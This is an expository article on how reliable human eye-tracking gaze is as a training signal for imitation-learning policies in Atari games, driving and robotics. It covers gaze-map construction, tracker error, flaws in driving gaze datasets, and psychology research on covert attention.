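# How reliable human gaze is as supervision for what an AI system should attend to

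## How gaze becomes a training signal

Gaze supervision trains an AI system on where people look while they do a task, as well as on what they do. Researchers have tried it on video games, simulated driving and robot arms, mostly within imitation learning, where a system learns a task from recordings of people performing it. An eye tracker records where the person looks during the task, and training steers the system towards those parts of the image in the hope that they hold the information that matters.

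The usual argument for training on gaze starts with a driving example. A driver sees a red light and brakes. A camera in the cab films the road and the dashboard, where a lamp is on whenever the driver presses the brake. A neural network that learns from this video to predict the driver's action can score very well by braking whenever the lamp is on, since a driver who is braking in one frame is almost always still braking in the next. This rule fails only in the frame where braking begins. If the network then controls the car, it runs the red light, because the lamp stays off until the car brakes and the network brakes only when the lamp is on.

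The lamp example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, who imagined two identical networks, one with the dashboard in view and one without. Both fit the training data, but only the one without the dashboard drives well. They measured the same failure in the Atari game Pong, where a network that saw the previous action printed on the screen predicted unseen demonstrations better than a network that didn't, but played worse. They also cite a driving experiment in which a network with access to the car's past positions predicted the driver better than one without it, but drove little more than half as far.

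A policy is a rule that takes in an observation and outputs an action. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the observation, where the demonstrator is the person whose behaviour the researchers recorded. This training does not distinguish a cause of the action from something that merely accompanies it, and causal confusion occurs when the policy relies on what merely accompanies the action. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) still uses the lamp example, describing the hazard on the road as a common cause that makes the driver brake and also lights the lamp.

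One remedy is to switch the lamp on or off by hand, leave the road as it is, and see whether the driver still brakes. She will ignore the lamp, which rules it out as a cause. De Haan and colleagues proposed queries of roughly this kind, but they take an expert's time and can put a driver in the dangerous situations that a half-trained network gets into. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) retell the example with a traffic light and judge it far too expensive to query the expert at every step. They propose using gaze instead and call it "a freely available data source", though they later allow that gaze data "may be costly to collect", which seems closer to the truth for anyone without an eye tracker. The driver looked at the traffic light and never at the lamp. If the recording includes where she looked, training can perhaps distinguish the two without querying her.

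### What the eyes do and what a tracker records

Gaze is informative because human vision is uneven. The fovea, the small central part of the retina, gives sharp vision over only one or two degrees of the visual field, about the width of a finger at arm's length. *Look, Focus, Act* (Chuang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that seeing this sharply everywhere would require a primary visual cortex roughly a thousand times larger. Vision away from the fovea is coarser, and it also differs in kind. *A review of interactions between peripheral and foveal vision* (Stewart, Valsecchi and Schütz, 2020) explains that nearby objects interfere with one another there, so a person sees the general texture of a region but not the shape and position of each thing in it.

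According to *Eye movements when viewing advertisements*, people make about three saccades a second, fast jumps of the eye that generally last 20 to 50 milliseconds, separated by fixations, pauses that last 200 to 300 milliseconds on average. Vision is largely suppressed during saccades, so the useful seeing happens during fixations. A person doing anything visually demanding therefore has to keep choosing where to point the fovea, and a camera can record those choices.

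Most eye trackers are cameras that film the eye, and software works out from the image of the pupil where the eye is pointing. In *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2*, Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) stress that the result is an estimate, however direct it may look, and that even the division of the signal into fixations and saccades depends on an algorithm's settings. The tracker produces a stream of gaze points, the places in the image at which the eyes are directed, several hundred or a thousand times a second. Each point must then be matched to its video frame. Chuang and colleagues, who record people steering a robot through a virtual-reality headset, give every image an identification number on its way to the headset, and the headset returns the gaze point with that number attached. Gaze has become easier to collect in large part because many such headsets now have built-in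 eye trackers.

### From gaze points to a gaze map

A single point is a poor training target. The tracker is slightly off, the fovea takes in an area, and people remember what they looked at a moment ago. Researchers therefore turn the points into a gaze map, a heat map over the image with a blurred spot at each gaze point. Banayeeanzade and colleagues build theirs for frame *i* like this:

$$\bar g_i = \sum_{j=-k}^{k} \alpha^{|j|}\; \mathcal{N}\big((x_{i+j},\, y_{i+j}),\; \gamma^2 \beta^{-2|j|} I\big)$$

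Here (x, y) is the gaze point in a given frame and 𝒩 is a Gaussian, a spot that is brightest in the middle and fades outwards. The symbol *I* means that the spot is round. The sum runs over the current frame and *k* frames on either side. The number α, which is below 1, makes a spot fainter the further its frame is from the current one. The number γ sets the width of the spot, and β, also below 1, makes spots from distant frames a little wider. The final step rescales the map to run from 0 to 1.

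In a small example with *k* = 4 and α = 0.7, the value used for Atari, the nine frames cover a bit under half a second at 20 frames a second. Suppose the driver looks at the traffic light up to and including the current frame, her eyes are in mid-jump in the next one, and she looks at a pedestrian in the last three. With β at 0.99, the spots from the most distant frames are only about 4 per cent wider than the central one, so the widening can be ignored. If the traffic light and the pedestrian are far enough apart that their spots don't overlap, the brightness at each is the sum of the weights of its spots.

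| Place | Frames | Sum of weights | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | −4 to 0 | 0.24 + 0.34 + 0.49 + 0.70 + 1 = 2.77 | 1 |
| Point in mid-jump | +1 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Pedestrian | +2 to +4 | 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 = 1.07 | 0.39 |
| Brake lamp | none | 0 | 0 |

The pedestrian gets weight in a frame where the driver has not yet looked at her. This is deliberate, because training uses recorded gaze, so later frames are available, and people tend to look at things shortly before they become important. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also expect saccades to drop out, because a fixation accumulates weight over many frames and a saccade does not. In the example, the saccade still has a quarter of the maximum weight, and it would have less only if it were further in time from the current frame.

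Brightness in such a map measures time spent looking, weighted by closeness to the present. It doesn't necessarily indicate importance. Hooge and colleagues point out that people also look longer at things that low contrast or clutter makes hard to see, and a heat map doesn't show the order in which they looked.

Researchers also choose the width of the spot. *AGIL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2018), an early system for Atari games, used a Gaussian with a standard deviation of one degree of visual angle. *Why We Look Where We Look* (2026), which compares human fixations on photographs with those of a model, used a quarter of a degree. The wider spot covers sixteen times the area. On a cluttered dashboard, that difference could determine whether a spot centered on a nearby object also covers the lamp.

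Many systems replace recorded gaze with predicted gaze, the output of a model trained to predict where people look. AGIL uses predicted gaze partly because no human gaze is available once the trained system plays by itself, and partly because a recorded point marks only one place when the player may be dividing attention among several. Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, used it because most robot datasets contain no gaze data.

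### Three uses of the map

The simplest method is to give the policy the gaze map as an extra input alongside the image. AGIL uses a variant in which the network processes both the original image and a copy darkened wherever the map's values are low.

A system can also use the map to crop or blur the image, so that the policy gets only some parts in detail. Chuang and colleagues cut the image into 20 patches, with small ones around the gaze point and larger, coarser ones towards the edges. An even grid of the small patches would need 324. Using the map this way or as an extra input requires gaze, or a prediction of it, whenever the policy runs. Chuang and colleagues' policy has to estimate where a person would look before it can act.

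A gaze loss requires gaze data only during training, so the trained policy can run on ordinary images. It is an extra term in the training objective that trains the network to make its model attention map match or cover the human gaze map. A model attention map shows the image regions to which the network gives weight or responds strongly. Most recent work uses this approach. In *GazeAct*, Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026) apply it to a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. They recorded 12,000 demonstrations on a two-armed robot, capturing the operator's gaze on the robot's own camera feed.

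A gaze loss can also act on a reward model, which scores behaviour by how good people judge it to be. In reward learning, the system trains this model first, then searches for actions that score highly. *Efficiently Guiding Imitation Learning Agents with Human Gaze* (Saran, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) added gaze to a method of this kind, in which the reward model learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Reward models, like policies, can pick up the wrong features. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which this happened even after training on large numbers of pairwise preferences.

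### The argument in six premises

Papers on gaze supervision tend to pass over the reasoning quickly. Chuang and colleagues write that gaze "presumably points to the most task-relevant part of the image", and a good deal rests on that adverb. Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues (2024), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*, advise anyone who uses eye movements as a stand-in for something else to spell out the chain from theory to data. For gaze supervision the chain looks something like this:

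1. The stored point is where a person doing the task looked.
2. What the person looked at, they attended to and took in. What they did not look at, they did not use.
3. What they attended to was task-relevant, meaning needed for choosing the right action, so that changing it would change what should be done.
4. The demonstrator was skilled enough to be a good guide.
5. The machine needs the information that the person needed.
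6. Training on the map makes the model use that information.

Premise 1 is often a matter of good equipment. With predicted gaze, however, the stored map may describe a scene that nobody wearing an eye tracker ever saw. GazeAct falls between measured and predicted gaze. The operator looks at one camera view at a time, and software computes where the same spot would appear in the other views. Where that computation is unreliable, a default map centred on the image replaces it.

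Premise 2 has a long history in research on reading, where psychologists call a similar premise the eye–mind assumption. It holds that the eye stays on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. Hessels and colleagues recount that the researchers who proposed it later loosened it, because difficulty with one word can add to the time spent on the next. The premise also requires attention to go where the eyes go, but people can attend to a place without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention. An eye tracker can at best record overt attention, when people look at the place they are attending to. Zhang and colleagues note that a player may also act on something seen several hundred milliseconds earlier or held in memory, in which case the gaze map for the current frame is paired with the wrong action.

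The lamp argument depends most on premise 3. Banayeeanzade and colleagues formalize it as the assumption that the demonstrator's gaze stays statistically the same when irrelevant things change and relevant things don't. In the car, this means that switching the lamp on or off would not change where the driver looks. They call this the ideal case and concede that even an expert can be distracted by something irrelevant.

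Someone can satisfy premises 1 to 3 and still be a bad model to copy. A learner driver who watches the road just in front of the bonnet may be using what she sees there, and it may be relevant to steering, while she misses what a better driver would notice further ahead. The data in this field come from a wide range of people. AGIL used three amateur players. Banayeeanzade and colleagues discarded every episode in which the demonstrator was distracted or performed poorly. They also collected their own Atari data after policies cloned from an earlier public dataset did badly, possibly because its players weren't good enough.

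Premise 5 shifts the subject from people to machines. People move their eyes because only the fovea, a small part of the retina, provides fine detail. A camera captures the whole frame at one resolution, so a policy doesn't need to look at an object to get its detail. A policy may also need information that a person has no reason to look at. A driver who read the speed limit a minute ago needn't look at the next sign, but a policy that gets one frame at a time has only that frame to use. Zhang and colleagues saw a version of this problem and kept the full image as a second input, since an image that is sharp only around the gaze point may lack things the player was holding in memory.

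The final premise is that changing a network's attention map changes what it bases its decisions on. A gaze loss acts on that map, which is only one part of a large system. In the model that Pani and Yang use, the loss acts on the attention from the verbal instruction to patches of the image, and a later step uses their features to produce the movements. It seems reasonable to expect the attention to influence the movements, but a network could have an attention map centered on the traffic light and still base its decision on the lamp.

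### Looked at and not looked at

Premise 2 contains two inferences, and neither follows from the other. The positive inference is that what a person looked at matters, and the negative inference is that what they did not look at does not matter.

The brake lamp example mainly shows why the negative inference is needed. The positive inference alone trains the network to use the traffic light, but not to stop using the lamp. A network that responds to both still fits the training data and may still fail on the road. To stop the network from relying on the lamp, training has to treat the absence of gaze as evidence that the lamp is irrelevant.

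In driving, too, the positive and negative inferences can fail separately. Ahlström, Kircher and colleagues (2021), in *Eye Tracking in Driver Attention Research*, describe a driver who means to go straight on at a junction and glances right to check for traffic. There is none, but her eyes land on a cyclist riding away from the junction. A gaze map would mark the cyclist, though he makes no difference to anything she is about to do. The positive inference is wrong about him, while the negative inference may be sound for the rest of the scene. The opposite happens when a driver watches the car in front and uses peripheral vision to follow the lane markings. The positive inference holds because the car matters, but the negative inference wrongly discards the markings. Both inferences fail in another case from Ahlström and colleagues, in which a driver glances over the shoulder and checks for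 overtaking cars with peripheral vision while looking at the guardrail, so the map marks the guardrail and leaves out the cars.

A false positive directs the policy's attention to something useless, which the policy may learn to disregard if it doesn't help predict the action. A false negative makes the policy less likely to use something it needs, and more data of the same kind will repeat the mistake.

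A gaze map can support a positive inference, that what the person looked at matters, and a negative one, that what they didn't look at doesn't. How exposed a system is to errors in these inferences depends on how it uses the map. A policy that receives the map alongside the full image can ignore the map, so this design requires neither inference. Cropping and blurring build in the negative inference, because they remove detail the person did not look at before the policy can learn whether it was useful. Gaze losses vary. Banayeeanzade and colleagues use both inferences, pushing the network's responses up where the demonstrator looked and down everywhere else. Saran and colleagues wanted only the positive one. They hold that being looked at is "sufficient (but not necessary)" for a feature to matter, and they set out to design a loss that doesn't penalize attention to places the person ignored.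 They still report that it partly relieves causal confusion. This is odd if relieving causal confusion depends on the negative inference, unless the loss introduces some of that inference in another way.

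## Errors and gaps in recorded gaze

Every use of a gaze map assumes that the recorded gaze points show where the person looked. In a quiet laboratory with a good tracker, the points are accurate to within about half a degree. In a moving car they can be far off, with the largest errors when the driver is turning or giving way.

### How far off a tracker is

*The fundamentals of eye tracking, Part 7* (Niehorster, Nyström and colleagues, 2026) defines accuracy as how close the reported gaze position is to the actual one, and precision as how close repeated measurements are to each other when the eye hasn't moved. Suppose a driver looks steadily at a traffic light while the tracker records a hundred gaze points. If the points form a tight cluster one degree to the left of the light, the tracker is precise but inaccurate. If they scatter widely but their average falls on the light, it is accurate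 but imprecise. Researchers express both measures in degrees, and a smaller number is better.

Nobody can observe the true gaze position directly. Researchers ask people to look at a dot and assume they do, so published accuracy figures describe cooperative people looking at motionless dots, often with their chin on a rest. Nyström, Hooge and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3*, put the error of most commercial screen-based trackers at around 0.5 degrees. Independent tests often find larger errors than the manufacturer states. Alecka, Serpa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the Wearable Eye Tracker Pupil Labs Neon*, tested a screen-based tracker and a pair of tracking glasses on 46 people. Cuve, Stojanov and colleagues (2021), in *Validation of Gazepoint low-cost eye-tracking and psychophysiology bundle*, tested the GP3 HD, which Banayeeanzade and colleagues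 later used for their Atari games and driving simulator.

| Tracker | Type | Maker's figure | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobii Pro Fusion | Screen-based | 0.3° | 1.23° |
| Gazepoint GP3 HD | Screen-based | 0.5–1° | 1.04–1.89°, depending on the place on the screen |
| Pupil Labs Neon | Glasses | 1.3° | 1.41° |

Eye-tracking glasses can be less accurate when people move and talk. Niehorster and colleagues cite a study of eye contact in which two people worked together 1.5 metres apart and the glasses were off by 1.73 to 3.37 degrees. At that distance the eyes and mouth are less than 3 degrees apart, so the researchers counted a look anywhere on the face as eye contact.

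Accuracy also drifts during a recording. Glasses and headsets slip when the wearer speaks or adjusts them. In *The impact of slippage on the data quality of head-worn eye trackers* (Niehorster, Santini and colleagues, 2020), nine people talked, raised their eyebrows and shifted the glasses by hand while looking at fixed targets. A later study, *How robust are wearable eye trackers*, reports that one model stayed within 3 degrees while another was off by more than 10, and that a head strap largely fixed the problem.

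Changes in light cause another kind of drift. Most trackers estimate gaze from the centre of the pupil, which can shift as the pupil widens or narrows, so a change in brightness can look like an eye movement. Nyström and colleagues report false shifts of up to several degrees and advise calibrating in the same light as the recording. This is easy enough indoors, but difficult when the light changes during the recording, as when a car enters a tunnel.

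Trackers can also report gaze late. Stein, Niehorster and colleagues timed three virtual-reality headsets against electrodes beside the eyes, which register a movement almost at once (*A Comparison of Eye Tracking Latencies Among Several Commercial Head-Mounted Displays*, 2021). The headsets lagged by 15, 36 and 52 milliseconds, while the EyeLink 1000, a laboratory tracker, had no measurable lag. In a recording at 20 frames a second, 52 milliseconds is about one frame. Researchers who know the delay can correct for it by shifting the data.

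### One degree on a game screen

Banayeeanzade and colleagues' players sat 65 centimetres from a 23.8-inch monitor, which in the usual widescreen format is about 52.7 centimetres wide and 29.6 high. One degree at that distance covers 65 × tan 1° ≈ 1.13 centimetres of screen. The policy, however, gets a version of the picture shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. If the game filled the height of the screen, each of those pixels stands for 29.6 / 84 ≈ 0.35 centimetres, and one degree comes to

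$$\frac{1.13}{0.35} \approx 3.2 \text{ pixels.}$$

That figure is vertical. Horizontally, one degree spans about 1.8 pixels if the software stretched the game across the whole monitor, and 4.2 if it kept the original proportions.

The ball in Breakout, one of the games used, is 2 pixels wide and 4 high in the console's original 160 by 210 picture. In the small image it is about 1 by 1.6 pixels, so a vertical error of one degree is twice the ball's height. Cuve and colleagues tested the GP3 HD with a monitor of almost the same size at a similar distance, and found a vertical error of about 1.7 degrees at the centre of the screen. That is five to six pixels in the small image, or more than two rows of Breakout bricks. They advise keeping targets at least 3 degrees apart, but objects in Atari games are often closer than that.

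The blur in the gaze map compensates for much of this error. Banayeeanzade and colleagues set the width of their spots to 15 for Atari. If the unit is pixels of the small image, the standard deviation is nearly 5 degrees, and a ball 5.5 pixels from the recorded gaze point still gets 93 per cent of the maximum brightness. But anything 15 pixels away gets 61 per cent, whether or not the player was interested in it. This makes the map weaker evidence that the player was ignoring something near the point of gaze.

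### The audit of driving data sets

Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2024), in *Data Limitations for Modeling Top-Down Effects on Drivers' Attention*, audited four public data sets that combine driving video with gaze, each holding four to six hours of video. DR(eye)VE and LBW contain the gaze of drivers on real roads. For BDD-A and MAAD, people in a laboratory watched driving videos on a monitor. MAAD uses the DR(eye)VE videos, so its viewers' gaze can be compared with the driver's gaze on the same drive.

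In on-road recordings, the driver wears eye-tracking glasses that record gaze relative to a head-mounted camera, but the training images come from a camera fixed to the car. Software matches features between the two pictures to compute a transformation, called a homography, that maps the gaze point from one to the other. Kotseruba and Tsotsos checked this step on 1,000 pairs of frames from each of the 74 DR(eye)VE videos, using gaze positions they had corrected by hand. In most videos the median error was within 20 pixels, in a picture 1,920 pixels wide. But over 13 per cent of the frames contained outliers, half of them off by more than 200 pixels. Errors were larger at night and in rain. They were also larger when the driver looked far to one side, because turning the head blurs the head camera's picture and leaves less overlap between the two views. The LBW dataset also places gaze wrongly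 in many frames with large head turns, but its makers did not release the raw recordings, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos could not measure the error.

Each road video has gaze from only one driver, so a single frame has few gaze points or none. DR(eye)VE therefore merges the points from 25 frames, or one second of driving. Merging them requires a further projection to account for the car's movement, and at night most of the outliers from that step exceed 200 pixels.

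Some recorded gaze points should not be in the attention map. Vision is suppressed during blinks and saccades, yet they make up 27 per cent of the data in DR(eye)VE and 18 per cent in MAAD. In DR(eye)VE, 3 per cent of fixations, and up to 10 per cent in some videos, were on things inside the car. The camera that films the training video sits on the roof, so a glance at the speedometer is mapped to a point somewhere on the road.

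Kotseruba and Tsotsos estimate that LBW lacks 26.5 per cent of its frames. The loss is 16 to 19 per cent while the driver is speeding up or slowing down, and 32 to 35 per cent during turns and lane changes. BDD-A consists of clips of about ten seconds around braking events, and many clips end before the junction or halfway through the turn. In several DR(eye)VE videos, the speed and position data lag behind the picture, in one case by nearly a minute, which would pair what the driver saw with what the car did much earlier.

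These errors are concentrated at junctions and lane changes, where drivers turn their heads most. The projection is least reliable then and, in LBW, frames are most often missing. Drivers can also look outside the picture, because the cameras cover at most 120 degrees and human vision covers about 200. A driving policy most needs guidance in these situations, because a wrong decision can cause a crash. Kotseruba's doctoral dissertation, *Investigating and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Attention*, likewise finds the data noisy, missing or inaccurate "particularly during safety-critical scenarios". An average over a whole data set barely reflects the problem, because driving steadily, speeding up and standing still account for 81 per cent of the frames in DR(eye)VE, and manoeuvres to the side for no more than 7 per cent in any of the sets.

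### Driving and watching

When the DR(eye)VE drivers had right of way, they and the MAAD viewers looked at much the same places. When the drivers had to yield, they often looked towards the mirrors and side windows, at the left and right edges of the picture, while the viewers' gaze stayed nearer the centre, a tendency researchers call centre bias. At one three-way junction, the driver repeatedly checked the joining road while the viewers mostly watched the middle of the picture or the passing vehicles.

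Kotseruba and Tsotsos mention two possible causes of the difference, but their comparison can't separate them. The viewers were watching rather than driving, so they had no decision to make and nothing happened to them if they missed a car. They also couldn't look where the driver looked, because most of the side road was off the screen. Separating the two causes would take something like a simulator with a wraparound screen, in which one person drives and another watches the same drive.

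Whatever the cause, a gaze map recorded in the laboratory marks the middle of the picture at a junction where a driver would look left and right. Training that treats areas without gaze as unimportant would then teach a policy to ignore the side road. Gaze recorded on the road only partly solves this problem. In a corrected version of DR(eye)VE, Kotseruba and Tsotsos moved gaze that fell outside the picture to its nearest edge. This preserves the direction of the look, but the image at that edge may not contain what the driver was looking at.

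### Pausing the game

Atari games allow much cleaner recordings. For *Atari-HEAD*, Zhang, Walshe and colleagues (2020) recorded four amateur players in 20 games with an EyeLink 1000 eye tracker. They checked the tracker against 16 known points at the end of each trial and found an average error of 0.40 degrees. On their screen, that is about one pixel of an 84 by 84 image, which is still close to the size of the Breakout ball.

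They also worried that players' reaction time would pair actions with the wrong frames. A person takes 250 to 300 milliseconds to react, and an Atari game normally runs at 60 frames a second. In their Breakout example, the player moves left 287 milliseconds after the ball's position makes the move necessary, so the recording pairs "left" with the frame 17 frames later. They therefore made the game pause at every frame until the player pressed a key.

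Pausing the game also makes play less tiring, which reduces blinking, and it prevents some oversights. In one example from Freeway, a game about getting a chicken across a road, the player was looking at a red car when a pink one hit the chicken. Complicated positions can need several fixations. In the game Frostbite, a player took 217 milliseconds and a single fixation on one frame, but 1,158 milliseconds and a sequence of fixations on another. In continuous play, the player would have had to act on the second frame before finishing that sequence.

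Gaze recorded on frozen frames isn't natural, because nothing moves and the player has time to inspect everything. At full speed, she has to choose what to look at and keep up with moving objects. The extra time may help supervision, since an object she ignores despite having time to look is more likely to be irrelevant than one she had no time for. But the gaze map may also include checks that no player would have time for at full speed, and it is a weaker guide to what a player looks at first under pressure.

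But the pauses were probably rare. Players could hold down a key to run the game at 20 frames a second, or 50 milliseconds a frame. The data set contains 7.9 million frames from 117 hours of play, an average of 53 milliseconds each, so the players must have held a key down most of the time. At that speed, a normal reaction still spans five or six frames, compared with 15 to 18 at full speed. The 329 million usable gaze samples, recorded at 1,000 a second, cover about 91 of the 117 hours, so more than a fifth of the playing time has no usable gaze data.

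Banayeeanzade and colleagues got poor results from behavioural cloning on Atari-HEAD, a public data set. Its players' scores were comparable to or better than world records in eight of the games, which is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the players weren't good enough. Perhaps decisions that a player reaches by studying a still picture are harder for a policy to copy.

### What predicted gaze inherits

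A model trained to predict gaze from recordings like these learns where particular people tended to look in particular videos, along with errors from the tracker and the projection. If it is trained on BDD-A, it imitates people who sat in a laboratory and watched clips chosen because they showed braking. A policy trained on the model's output cannot distinguish this laboratory gaze from the gaze of someone driving.

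Kotseruba and Tsotsos trained existing gaze models on the driving data and scored them by situation, mainly using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted and recorded gaze maps agree and grows as they differ. SCOUT, which had the best score of the five models on DR(eye)VE, scored 0.81 when the driver kept to her speed and lane and 1.61 when she turned or changed lanes. At junctions without traffic lights, it scored 1.10 when she had right of way and 3.11 when she had to yield. The other models also did worse on turns and yielding.

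Kotseruba and Tsotsos attribute the models' poor scores to flaws in the gaze recordings, mainly by ruling out other explanations. They found no significant correlation between a model's score in a situation and how common that situation was in the data. Heavy traffic doesn't seem to explain the scores either, since only 22 to 27 per cent of the difficult scenes involved a conflicting vehicle. The scores are hard to interpret because the test maps come from the same flawed recordings, so a bad score at a junction may mean that the model predicted badly or that the recorded gaze is in the wrong place. Kotseruba's dissertation suggests that the recordings are only part of the problem. Corrected gaze maps improved the models but did not make them capture the effects of the task, and a model that was also given the driver's actions and the context did 30 per cent better on the hardest scenarios.

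A good score can mislead too. SCOUT's divergence on LBW was only 0.31, but LBW's maps use a spot so wide that it covers much of the picture, so a vague prediction matches it well. On a measure of how high the prediction is at the recorded gaze points, SCOUT scored 0.27 on LBW and 3.89 on DR(eye)VE.

### Which errors average out

Nyström and colleagues note that averaging reduces random scatter in proportion to the square root of the number of signals, so the average of 25 independent samples with a scatter of 0.4 degrees has a scatter of 0.08 degrees. The reduction is smaller if neighbouring samples share some of their error. Blinks can remove up to about 10 per cent of a recording, but they have little effect on comparisons between objects as long as they are equally likely wherever the person is looking.

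If a tracker consistently reports gaze one degree too high, recording for longer won't remove the error. Combining data from many people, each calibrated separately, partly cancels offsets in different directions, so the combined gaze is more spread out but centered in roughly the right place. This requires more people than the three players recorded for AGIL or the four for Atari-HEAD, and it fails if the tracker errs in the same direction for everyone. Researchers can instead measure the offset at known points and subtract it.

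Errors tied to a situation are harder to remove, because more recordings made in the same way will contain the same errors at the same junctions. Kotseruba and Tsotsos doubt that adding more turns and junctions will help much until the recording improves. They ask for synchronized cameras that together cover 180 degrees, and for calibrated cameras so that software can place the gaze accurately. They also want labels for distraction and for glances into the cabin, and laboratory viewers who get the same instructions as the drivers. These changes would help future data sets but cannot restore what the original camera never filmed, such as a side road.

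## Attending without looking and looking without seeing

Even a perfect eye tracker would record only where the eyes point. People can take in things they aren't looking at, and they can look straight at something without noticing it.

### Attention away from the eyes

The nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz demonstrated covert attention on himself. In *No Advantage for Separating Overt and Covert Attention in Visual Search*, MacInnes, Jóhannesson and colleagues (2020) recount how he sat in a darkened room, kept his eyes on a small pinhole and chose to attend to a region to one side. When a flash briefly lit the room, he could recognize letters in that region, while letters elsewhere were a blur.

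Posner, Snyder and Davidson (1980), in *Attention and the Detection of Signals*, describe a way to measure attention shifting without eye movement. People kept their eyes on the centre of a screen while a cue indicated the left or right side. One second later, a small square appeared 7 degrees to one side, which was the side indicated 80 per cent of the time, and they pressed a key as soon as they saw it. Compared with a neutral cue, people responded faster when the square appeared on the expected side and slower when it appeared on the other, by about the same amount. They used the same key for both sides, so the cue couldn't have helped them prepare a particular response. Their eyes moved by more than a degree on fewer than 4 per cent of trials, and those trials made no difference to the result.

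Seven degrees is well outside the fovea. On the screen that Banayeeanzade and colleagues used for Atari, it would be about 23 pixels of an image 84 pixels high. Posner and colleagues also concluded that an unexpected signal slows people about as much at the point of gaze as in the periphery, so looking at a place doesn't guarantee attending to it.

Covert attention seems to take some effort. In another experiment by Posner and colleagues, six people watched for lights 8 or 24 degrees from the centre of the display. When a new cue preceded every trial, they responded faster to the expected light than after a neutral cue. This gain disappeared when the researchers told them only once, at the start of a block of trials, that one light would be much more likely than the others. The researchers suspect that, without reminders, people stopped keeping their attention on the likely place. The researchers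 didn't monitor eye movements in this experiment, relying on their earlier finding that such movements didn't affect the results.

### Two rows of digits and one fixation

Posner's task measures how fast people detect a signal. Heyman, Montemayor and Grisanzio (2017), in *Dissociating Attention and Eye Movements in a Quantitative Analysis of Attention Allocation*, tested whether people can use different information while looking at the same place. Each trial briefly showed two rows of three digits, one above the other. The researchers adjusted the display time, typically to about 160 milliseconds, so that each participant could add up one row but not both. Seven numbers then appeared, and participants had to pick the one that was the sum of a row. They didn't usually know in advance which row it would be, though one row was more likely than the other throughout the session.

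Twenty-four students were tested, and the analysis used the 16 with the best eye-tracker calibration for their setting. For eight of them, the rows were 15 degrees apart, and correct answers depended on where the eyes were. Gaze positions that were good for the top row were bad for the bottom row. For the other eight, the gap was only 0.32 degrees, and every gaze position that gave correct answers for the bottom row also worked for the top row. Yet on any one trial they could answer about only the row they had attended to, and did no better than chance on the other (14 per cent, with seven options).

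Heyman and colleagues conclude that attention moved between the rows from trial to trial while the eyes stayed where they were. They infer attention from the answers, and they acknowledge that the limit may be in reading the digits or holding them in memory. Some people may have seen both rows but had time to add up only one. This hardly matters for gaze supervision, because in either case the person used one row, and the gaze map would look the same whichever row it was, even with a better tracker. The two rows and the gap between them span about one degree, so even AGIL's fairly narrow spot would cover both.

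In the same experiment, the students' accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent when the digits were roughly 1.25 to 5 degrees from the point of gaze. These distances are approximate because Heyman and colleagues measured them from the middle of fairly large areas of the screen. Five degrees on the Atari screen is about 16 pixels of the small image, so a player may be able to use much of the picture that a one-degree spot leaves dark. She would probably do worse than the students, who read digits on an otherwise empty screen, because clutter impairs peripheral vision.

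### Just before a saccade

Covert attention is less of a problem when the eyes soon follow, as they often do. *Delayed Saccades, but Not Delayed Manual Aiming Movements, Require Visual Attention Shifts* (Deubel and Schneider, 2003) describes a 1996 experiment in which people had to tell an E from a reversed E while preparing a saccade. The letter disappeared before their eyes moved. People did well when it was where they were about to look, but were close to chance when it was only a degree away.

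A 2003 study tested whether attention could be separated from a planned saccade. Six people saw a ring of characters around the centre of the screen. They knew where the letter they had to identify would appear, and an arrow showed them where to look, but they had to wait for a tone before moving their eyes. Even when the tone came 1.2 seconds after the arrow, they recognized the letter best when it appeared where they were about to look. When people pointed at the target instead of looking at it, their attention could leave it after a delay of about 300 milliseconds.

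Other experiments support the link, with some limits. Bortoluzzi, Carlos-Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Presaccadic attentional shifts are not modulated by saccade amplitude*, found that 16 people could see fainter patterns where they were about to look, and that the benefit was the same for 4-degree and 12.5-degree saccades. *Presaccadic attention sharpens visual acuity* reports that acuity also drops at other places just before a saccade. But *Presaccadic attention does not facilitate the detection of changes* found that people became more willing to report a change at the saccade's target but no better at telling whether one had occurred. Kowler, Anderson and colleagues (1995), in *The Role of Attention in the Programming of Saccades*, found that people could spare some attention for other places while barely impairing the saccade, but the study had only two participants, one of them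 Kowler.

If attention moves before the eyes do, an eye tracker records the shift slightly late. At 20 frames a second, a fixation lasts about four to six frames. In the last frame or two, a driver's gaze may still be on a traffic light while the driver is already attending to a pedestrian. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' gaze map happens to capture this shift because it also includes gaze from the next few frames. A map made only from current and past gaze would miss it.

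According to premotor theory, attending to a place depends on preparing to look at it. Casteau and Smith (2019), in *Associations and Dissociations between Oculomotor Readiness and Covert Attention*, reviewed the evidence and rejected the theory for attention that people direct deliberately, though they think it may hold for attention that a sudden event attracts. In several experiments, people who prepared a saccade and then cancelled it were no better at noticing things at the place they had planned to look at. Casteau and Smith also describe a stroke patient who could look accurately to the left and perceived things better there just before the eyes moved, but couldn't attend there while keeping the eyes still. It seems that looking at a place usually requires attending to it first, but people can attend to a place without then looking at it.

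### Watching three targets from between them

When people have to watch several things at once, they may not look directly at any of them. Fluharty, Jentzsch and colleagues (2016), in *Eye fixation during multiple object attention*, asked people to attend to three, four or five places in an array of changing letters and to click when a numeral appeared at one of them. Most people rested their eyes near the average position of the attended letters, often for several seconds. There was little sign that they looked at the letters in turn.

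They don't seem to have attended to the letters in turn either. Earlier estimates suggest that switching attention between two places takes 125 to 250 milliseconds, but people took only 18 milliseconds longer to respond when watching five letters than when watching three. They also detected the numeral about as often in both cases.

Participants were told to keep "a single natural gaze position", so the experiment can't show how often they would do this unprompted. The letters also stayed in place, but Fluharty and colleagues cite research on moving targets in which people looked near the centre of the group more often than at the targets.

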